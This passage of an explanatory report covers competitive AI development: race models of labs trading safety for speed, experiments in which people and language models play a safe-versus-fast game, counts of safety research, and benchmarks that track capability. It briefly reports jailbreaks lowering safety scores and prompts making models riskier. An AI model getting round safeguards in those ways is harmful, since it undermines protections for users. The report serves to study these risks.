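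The result depends heavily on the assumed 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. At 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. Below about 12%, impatience and shared danger push labs past the 50% share without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, although those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff and so should give lower figures than surveys that did. Even at 10%, the labs would gain from a common rule, because the value of a month at racing speed would be 0.63%, still more than 0.25%.

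The model also breaks down when the stretch is short. If it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no level of competition makes 50% research a stable choice. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so each month at a given level is more dangerous and hurrying through reduces exposure more. A lab would do better to nearly stop or to go as fast as possible. A stretch this short is plausible, since the median forecasts that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months.

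Real companies would probably agree to a delay shorter than 69 months. The labs' payoffs leave out both revenue from customers during the stretch and the benefit customers get from better models, so the labs lose almost nothing but time in a near-halt. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47%. But the rule is based only on what the labs stand to lose. A government that counted everyone else's losses might want a longer delay than the labs would.

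### Restraint by one lab, and findings that everyone shares

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two respond as they like. They slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. Most of it comes from nearly eliminating one of the three sources of danger, which would lower the probability to about 61% even if the other two labs continued at 50%.

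The rivals might also respond by speeding up, depending on how the prize compares with what each lab keeps if it loses. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what a losing lab keeps, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' speed.

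A promise by all three labs to slow down together would not hold without enforcement. At the agreed pace, one more month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, while a racing lab needs a reduction of 8.25% to be willing to wait. Each lab would therefore gain by breaking the promise while the others kept it.

In theory, complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead. Any lab's research would advance all three labs together, so it would no longer gain a private advantage in return for a danger that fell mostly on others. Labs do too little safety research because they are reluctant to fund a public good, and here the same reluctance would make people safer by slowing capability research.

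Real open releases differ from those in the theoretical model. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and labs keep some of their research private. A company can also release an open-weight AI model without explaining how to build the next one. The theoretical model also leaves out the spread of published findings to foreign competitors and the danger of misuse by people who download an AI model.

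The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower use of the same idea. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish the code and results. A regulator would not need to decide whether a project was really safety work, because a company that used this share for capability research would have to publish that too, which would help its competitors. The forecasters admit that companies might keep their best models and methods out of the published experiments, making the research less relevant to the systems that matter.

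### Firms that can watch and respond

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps to it, so it cannot punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, the two firms can, because each sees the other's progress towards the rising safety threshold and can change speed at any moment.

Whether that threat is enough to sustain restraint depends on what a firm gives up by slowing down. Its profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each loses its own growth but also escapes its rival's. If a leader slows while its rival keeps coming, it loses its own growth and gets nothing back. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let λ be the rate at which disasters arrive when firms run ahead of safety. If λ is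 constant, then

- restraint can last if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β)
- endless racing is also stable unless λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, each firm wants to do what its rival does. The heads of two leading developers have described their own position similarly. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined it, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. These statements don't commit the firms to anything, so they are only weak evidence that the firms would stop.

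Faster safety progress makes restraint easier in this model because a firm gives up less by keeping pace with safety. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A danger of 0.3, which makes restraint impossible when g is 0.5, would then rule out endless racing. But if the danger increases gradually as capability gets further ahead of safety, an endless race can remain stable however close safety progress comes to the firms' top speed.

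Waiting too long can also rule out an agreement to pause. A leader already far above the safety threshold would have to pause for so long that it prefers to keep racing and accept the risk, so an agreement that would have held a few years earlier may no longer be in anyone's interest.

Secrecy weakens the threat of a rival's response, which keeps firms from racing. Suppose safety advances at half the top speed of capability work, and new capabilities stay hidden for six months before release. A firm that starts racing in secret will gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. When the danger is moderate, firms will keep holding back only if the delay before a rival can respond is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this delay by admitting outside evaluators who track their internal models.

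This seems to conflict with the 2013 race model, in which teams often behaved more dangerously once they knew one another's capabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls information that does harm by spreading an information hazard. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the hazard depends on how decisive a small lead is. They replaced the 2013 rule, under which the better performer always wins, with one that leaves room for luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

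e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and almost always if m is 100.

As in the 2013 model, learning a rival's capability makes closely matched states less careful and other states more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. Ignorance about a rival can also start an unnecessary race. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

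It is not obvious how decisive the AI race is. A race is likely to be highly decisive when the new technology extends an existing one, as when a company trains a larger model by a known method. It will be less decisive if the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

### When safety progress invites more speed

Safety work can change how fast developers want to go. In Gan's model, forcing every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1% with the 25% safety share and 5.8% with the usual 5%. The White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, would therefore change the race little.

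More productive safety research has a similar effect. If labs learned 25% more from each month of it and kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they speed up, and it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the faster pace cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. So safety work still helps, though less than it would if labs ignored it when choosing their speed. The offset may be smaller in reality, because a lab that spends 75% on research and 25% on safety has nothing left for customers, which few companies could afford.

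The contrast with Fudenberg and Koh comes from what the safety work achieves. In their model, progress that raises the safety threshold lets restrained firms move faster, so they give up less by holding back. Progress that only makes it less dangerous to run ahead of the threshold lowers λ, which favours racing. A reliable way to verify that a stronger model is under control would raise the threshold. A filter that catches some of the harm from a model nobody fully understands would be closer to the kind of progress that lowers λ.

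*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a case in which the offset is larger than the gain. Two rival states develop a military technology. Their knowledge grows by chance through three levels, and at the third they can deploy the technology without risk. Before then, each state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Winning gives a state a payoff of 0, losing gives it −e and a disaster gives both states −1, where e is again enmity.

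Suppose that enmity is 0.3, one state is at the second level and its rival is at the first. In one of the numerical examples, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster at each attempt. If the strongest version carries a 21% risk, both states wait, and if the lagging state catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Under these rules, the overall chance of disaster works out to about 4%. If safety research cuts the risk of the strongest version to 16%, both states deploy it immediately, including the one that is behind, and the overall chance rises to about 17%. Cutting the risk to 5% would lower the overall chance to about 5%.

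Improving safety increases the risk only if states are currently holding back and the improvement is large enough to tempt them to deploy but too small to make deployment safe. Major militaries may be in this position with fully autonomous weapons, which they have refrained from fielding partly for fear of terrible mistakes. If rivals would deploy their strongest systems anyway, any improvement in safety reduces the risk. Rivals are more likely to do this when enmity is high, so safety research is least likely to backfire between the bitterest rivals. But high enmity makes everything else worse. It leads a lagging state with a reasonable chance of winning to gamble on technology it barely understands, though the state may become more careful if it catches up.

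Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial safety improvement until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safe enough to serve as a substitute. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and, in exchange, the laggard gives up the risky technology.

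There are two further replies. First, a state has to notice that the risk has fallen before it can respond, and one that underestimated the risk would have deployed already. Second, deployment in this model brings only an advantage over the rival, whereas most commercial AI has other benefits, so an increase in its use is not in itself a loss. For example, a safer medical system that doctors use more often may cause more accidents in total and still save lives.

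Another argument is that safety research can put a less safe lab in the lead, even though it makes every lab that applies it safer. Unless the law requires labs to act on a new safety finding, they can ignore it. Cautious labs lose time adopting the extra test or safeguard, while reckless labs carry on. If a lead attracts investment, and better models help to build the next ones, a small delay can grow until a reckless lab is far ahead.

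The argument holds for findings that add to a careful lab's work, but many findings reduce that work. Suppose a cautious lab spends three months testing each model by hand, while its rival does no testing. If researchers discover a new kind of failure that takes two more months to check for, the cautious lab falls two months further behind. If they instead invent an automatic test that does the original work in one month, the cautious lab gains two months on its rival, which had no testing time to save.

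The benefit of one lab's restraint also depends on whether a lab that falls behind loses resources. In Gan's model, every lab's computing power grows at the same rate whatever its position, and one lab's restraint lowers the total danger even though its rivals do not match it. If investors and customers leave a lab that slows down, the benefit could shrink or disappear as reckless labs take over its share of the industry. A common rule would remove this disadvantage by making every lab adopt the same safeguard. Regulators can write such a rule only after someone has discovered the problem and found a way to test for it, so the risk of losing investors and customers is a reason to pair safety research with regulation rather than to do less of it.

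## Experiments: how people and AI models choose between safe and fast

Race models, which assume that everyone works out the best strategy and follows it, predict that competitors cut safety to stay ahead of a close rival. To see what people actually do, experimenters pay them to play a race game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act for a company racing for technological supremacy.

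### The game

In each round, both players choose at the same moment between Safe development, which takes them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which takes them 1.5 steps. They then see each other's choice. From the fifth round on, every round has a 20% chance of being the last. Each round also pays a small sum:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
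| **You play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, or each tied player, then risks a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race, while the loser faces no such risk. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

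Here is an invented five-round race between Ana and Ben, with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's pay | Ben's pay | Ana's total steps | Ben's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 6 | 6.5 |

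Ben wins by half a step and has 108.4 units. He chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so he has a 36% chance of losing everything, and he keeps 69.4 units on average. Ana keeps her 6.6 units. If both had played Safe throughout, each would have had 55 units and no risk. But if Ana had done that, Ben could have beaten her with a single Unsafe round and only a 12% chance of losing everything.

### Two failed predictions

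Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting their data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% of the time at 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk to predict their choices in the race. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but this pick did not predict how they raced.

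The first failure is surprising because the expected payoff from unsafe play depends heavily on the level of risk. In a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 27 units when the maximum risk is 60% and about 7 when it is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe each get 59 at either level.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely statistically significant. But the groups played at different times and differed in makeup, with 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Unsafe was also not a reckless choice at 10%, since two players who always chose it could expect 61 units each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

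### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. These exploratory results are weaker evidence, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. The table shows how much three factors multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in three of their regressions. A multiplier of 2.3, for example, turns a 50% chance into a 70% chance. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

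| | Simple regression | Regression with interactions | Regression registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 2.3 (p < 0.001) | 1.8 (p = 0.002) | 1.3 (p = 0.057) |
| One step further behind | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.3 (p = 0.048) | 1.3 (p = 0.064) |
| Chose Unsafe in the first round | 1.2 (p < 0.1) | 1.2 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

The response to the rival's last move is the best supported of the three. The payments in each round do not explain it, because Unsafe pays 1.4 units more whatever the rival does. Participants may have been trying to keep up, or they may have been reciprocating, as people often do in repeated games without a race.

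Even this result is less certain than it looks, because two people who both like speed will seem to copy each other even if neither pays attention to the other. The preregistered regression accounts for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, which may be why the factor drops to 1.3.

The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is more fragile. In the simple regression, people who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The link appears only in the regressions with interactions, where the factor of 1.3 applies after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly negative. The simple regression could be hiding a real effect, since caution causes people to fall behind and so makes trailing players look safer, but the data are not enough to tell whether it is.

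People who chose Unsafe first were somewhat more likely to choose it again later. Their temperament could explain this as easily as any influence of the first choice on later ones. All these factors together leave most of the variation between decisions unexplained.

### What older contests add

This experiment had no solo version, so it cannot show that having a rival made people less careful. They may have chosen Unsafe more than half the time because they enjoy gambling. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) did include a solo version. Each participant watched a project whose value tended to fall and decided when to stop it. In the contest, the player who stopped at the higher value won a prize. In the solo version, the best choice was to stop at once. Participants took similar risks in both versions. When the value fell fastest, they were less likely to stop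 at once in the solo version than in the contest.

Other experiments do find that competition affects risk-taking. Embrey and colleagues describe one by Eriksen and Kvaløy in which people took more risk as a tournament became more competitive, even though the best strategy was to take none. In *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) let each player choose how many of 100 boxes to collect. More boxes meant more chips and a better chance of the prize, but one chip was red and destroyed the rest. When each player's chance of winning was proportional to their chips, people took about 36 boxes with one rival and 35 with seven. When the player with the most chips always won, they took 38 with one rival and 51 with seven. Only six groups of eight played each version, but the result suggests that having more rivals increases risk-taking mainly when a small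 lead decides the contest.

Professional athletes behave in a similar way with much more at stake. In biathlon, skiing hard just before shooting makes athletes miss more often. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, found that athletes skied faster before the final shoot when more rivals were close to them. Differences in the athletes' taste for risk did not explain the pattern. The rivals were not randomly assigned, so this is an association, but it fits the prediction that close races are more dangerous.

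In experiments, how competitors respond to falling behind depends on what they can do about it. In *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka had pairs of people choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and the trailing player tended to take more risk. But in patent-race experiments, where catching up costs money, trailing players often give up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round of 470 races. Tied players averaged about 1.7, leaders about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. An earlier experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002), did not find that leaders put in more effort than followers who were not far behind.

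These results are compatible if people who fall behind gamble when doing so has little immediate downside and give up when catching up takes a lot of resources. In the AI race game, going faster has no immediate penalty and even earns players extra. A real AI developer that falls behind can save money by skipping tests, but it must also pay for the computing power to catch up. It might therefore cut corners when it is slightly behind and leave the race when it is far behind.

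### Language models in the same game

In August 2026 a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han had seven AI language models each play the game against a copy of itself (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Most of the models are small and cheap. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices by people and by five of the models. The human figures leave out the first round.

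| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The two Claude models were more cautious than people overall. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Two players who could agree on a joint plan would do the same, since at 10% they gain slightly from both playing Unsafe. But Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself, which is unusually easy to coordinate with, so this result does not show how it would treat a different rival.

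GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it chose its moves differently. When Pham and colleagues used the state of the game to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Sonnet 5. People also varied more. When the researchers sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while Opus 5 showed only two.

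Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew. But these races cannot isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the payments also changed with the number of players. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 unit per round in a two-player race, earns nothing in a four-player race, and loses 0.2 units in a five-player race.

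The instructions affected the AI models' choices far more than the number of players did. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story around the game. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but when the rules stayed the same and the story changed, it sometimes chose Unsafe in about a third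 of decisions. These results are therefore poor evidence of how companies behave, though better evidence that a sentence in the prompt can change how cautious an AI model is in a race.

### From players to companies

A £2 prize is tiny compared with what an AI company stands to gain, and people might think harder about a 90% risk if it threatened their livelihood. Companies can employ specialists to calculate risks. The biathlon results suggest that close competition encourages risk-taking even when the stakes are high, but they do not show whether a large organisation responds to danger better than someone playing online for 20 minutes. Professional experience does not necessarily make people calmer about competition. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirchler and colleagues in which students took more risk only when a tournament gave them a financial incentive to, while finance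 professionals also did so when only their rank was at stake.

The AI race game leaves out public harm. A setback hurts only the player who causes it, so the game cannot test whether developers neglect risks to other people. It also cannot test the argument that a firm may as well race because it would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. Losing carries no risk in the game, and when the maximum risk is 90%, a player can even benefit from staying half a step behind an Unsafe rival. Real developers can cause accidents even when they are in second place, and other developers' accidents can hurt them.

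The game also has no regulators, and the players cannot talk or make binding promises. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure through transparency, monitoring and credible commitments. These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them, because every pair played under the same competitive rules.

The tendency to copy a rival is the finding most likely to carry over to companies, although it depends on what they can see. Participants saw after every round whether their rival had played Safe or Unsafe. A company sees when a rival releases a model but often cannot see which tests the rival skipped. It may hurry to match a release that was fast for reasons other than skipped tests, and it has little chance to copy safety work it cannot see.

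## Counts: papers, money, staff and results

Companies can hide their safety tests from rivals, but much safety research is published and can be counted. In 2026, researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) to identify safety papers. It found 9 among 2,701 papers for 2019 (0.3%) and 999 among 11,979 for 2026 (8.3%), not including NeurIPS in 2026.

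Safety papers rose from about one in 300 of the papers the conferences accepted in 2019 to about one in 12 in 2026. Over the same period, the yearly number of papers on other subjects rose from 2,692 to 10,980, an increase more than eight times as large as the increase in safety papers. Whether the growing share or the widening gap matters more depends on how widely safety results apply. A few good papers can serve a very large field if, for example, a method for catching deceptive outputs works on every model. But if each new capability brings a danger of its own, safety researchers have more to study every year, and one paper in 12 may be too few.

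The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety (mainly the dangers of advanced models and of systems that pursue unintended goals), reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The "other" papers therefore include more than capability work. Random mislabelling cannot explain the rise in safety papers. Even if all 9 from 2019 were mislabelled, the same error rate would yield only about 40 false safety papers in 2026. But the model may have missed some early safety papers. If the true number in 2019 was 18, the share rose about 12-fold instead of 25-fold. Authors also have more reason to mention safety in an abstract once the subject is popular, and the model did not read past the abstract.

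The 2,328 safety papers from all years make up 4.2% of the total, but that share depends heavily on whether borderline subjects are included. Of these papers, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which is hard to separate from explainability. Without them, the share is 3.0%. Another 457 are about alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend and often makes it a better product. Excluding those as well lowers the share to 2.2%. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, and 9 are about control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

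Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Five of the 9 papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the researchers could check. This counts against the simplest public-goods argument, which predicts that people will wait for somebody else to do the work. Academics earn citations and jobs by sharing methods freely, so they have a private reason to supply this public good.

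### The same conferences, a different trend

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports very different results for the same three conferences. It counts papers with keywords connected to "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy and explainability as well as security and safety. These papers made up about 8% of the total at each conference in 2025, and the proportion has been flat since 2019.

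Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Researchers were already writing about fairness and explainability in 2019, so a broad count starts high and has less room to grow. But the narrow share for 2026 is as large as the broad share for 2025, which suggests that the keyword search misses many papers that a language model recognises. Stanford HAI found that security and safety had become the largest subject within its broad category, with 641 papers at six conferences in 2025, up 23% in a year.

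*The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, also uses a broad definition of safety, which includes work on gender bias and explainable machine learning. It counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. The yearly number roughly quadrupled, but safety made up only 2% of AI research. The share is small despite the broad definition because the total includes AI articles of every kind, from journals and minor conferences as well as the leading ones. The count leaves out articles without an English title or abstract.

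*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and a colleague, 2025) took a third approach, covering only generative AI papers from five large companies and six American universities, and including work on the reliability of products already in use.

| Count | What it includes as safety | What it compares safety with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 language-model count | Dangers of advanced models and unintended goals | All papers at three leading conferences | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
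| Stanford HAI | Safety, security, fairness, privacy, explainability | All papers at the same conferences | About 8%, flat from 2019 to 2025 |
| ETO | Safety, fairness, explainability and more | All AI articles with an English title or abstract | 2% for 2017–2022 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability, before and after release | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | 16% for companies, 12% for universities, 2020 to March 2025 |

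Credible counts can support either the claim that safety research is negligible or the claim that it is booming. The narrow count is the most relevant to whether safety work keeps pace with capability work, because it comes closest to measuring work on the disasters that race models describe. The broad counts are more informative about work on harmful uses, such as biased lending or surveillance.

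### What companies leave out

Companies published a larger share of safety papers than universities did, which seems to weaken the claim that commercial incentives hold back safety research. But Strauss and colleagues found that the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, compared with 6% at the universities. Six company papers covered persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and none examined whether users become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both every day.

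Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, together with a school of thought that sees the main danger in the model itself rather than in how people use it. The commercial explanation is plausible because publishing a better training method promotes a company's product, while publishing evidence of addiction gives lawyers material to use against the company. However, the researchers searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a paper on emotional dependence that used other words. Companies may also study these harms privately, which would help their own users but keep the results from everyone else.

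Private research is a worse problem for comparing safety with capability. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model classify 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, based on their titles. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Readers soon questioned the ranking because Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate website that Finke had not included, and DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models.

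One reader also pointed out that leading developers rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model. Suppose a company does 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability ones. Safety then makes up 40% of its published projects but only 10% of all its projects. If the company starts publishing less of its capability work, safety's share of its publications will rise even if its mix of projects stays the same.

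### Staff, money and computing power

Staff numbers avoid that problem, although they depend on whose work counts as safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations and estimates how many people work full-time on safety at each, using team pages, LinkedIn and published research. The total is about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 the same author had estimated 300 and 100.

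The technical safety field grew by about 21% a year, according to a curve fitted to the data. A reader compared this with figures suggesting that capability staff were growing by 30–40% a year. If both rates are right, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher is falling. If capability staff grew by 35% a year, the ratio would fall by about 10% a year, or 42% over five years.

These growth rates are unreliable because the estimate assumes that each organisation has always had its present staff. It counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, for example, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The present total is probably also too low. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, and readers thought the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were too small. One reader noticed that the author keeps discovering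 people who had been in the field for years, and inferred that the true total might be 50–100% higher, though even 1,200 people would be a small field.

Much of the money from outside the companies comes from a few sources. Of the conference papers above, 120 acknowledge the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, while 10 acknowledge the next most frequently named philanthropic funder. In February 2025 the foundation invited proposals for technical safety research, planning to spend about $40 million over five months. Public money is on a similar scale. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million from the programme's partners.

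By comparison, Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% of that revenue came from data centres. Nvidia takes in more from data centres in an hour than either safety programme has to spend. Grants mostly pay for people, while data centres mostly serve customers, so the comparison shows only the difference in scale, not how much safety research would be enough.

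Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the number of technical safety researchers grew by 21% a year, computing capacity per safety researcher rose about 20-fold in three years.

Businesses that use AI also spend money on responsible AI. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 22% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion budgeted $50 million or more for responsible AI. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $50 million is less than 0.2% of revenue.

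The most useful figure would be the share of a frontier developer's computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power. The company published an estimate that safety took about 6% of its AI research and development computing in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

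Anthropic's figure is less than the roughly 9% of research computing that racing labs give to safety in Gan's model of an AI takeoff, and far below the minimum that the AI Futures Project proposed. But it covers one week at one company, and Anthropic chose what to count as safety. Some safety research also needs little computing power, so safety's share of staff could be larger. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them more useful, particularly since developers have broken promises to provide computing power for safety.

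A lab could also divert computing power from serving customers to safety work. Gan finds that if the lab used most of it early, so that the resulting knowledge was useful for longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. With the same limit on lost customer service, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. This is encouraging for a company that wants to be safer without falling behind, though a 51% chance of catastrophe is still very high.

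Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest models. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose, the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, which added questions and scored companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. But the 2025 scores range from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so the low-scoring companies could disclose more if they chose to.

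### Safety scores that follow capability

Papers, staff and budgets are all inputs. A model's score on a safety test is the most obvious measure of outcomes, but it may rise for reasons unrelated to safety work, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing*. They combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely each safety test tracked that score.

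Scores on many safety tests closely tracked general capability, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. A model that knows more facts repeats fewer common misconceptions, so a developer can improve its truthfulness score just by building a bigger model. That improvement is real and benefits users, but it would have happened without a safety team, so it is not evidence that safety work is keeping up. Other measures, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), had little connection with capability. On tests of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were rated more dangerous.

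Few developers report results on tests where scores don't improve with capability. Stanford HAI checked seven leading models and found that nearly all the developers reported results on the same well-known capability tests, but most of the entries for responsible AI tests were blank. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible AI tests. The companies do test safety internally, but each does it in its own way, so outsiders can't compare the results.

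On HELM Safety, a standard collection of independent safety tests, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, so it is hard to tell good safeguards from mediocre ones by their scores. Several leading models also earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings for ordinary use on AILuminate, another independent test, but every model did worse when testers used jailbreaks. A high score for ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about misuse, because people who want help with a weapon will keep trying after a refusal.

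### How well safeguards hold

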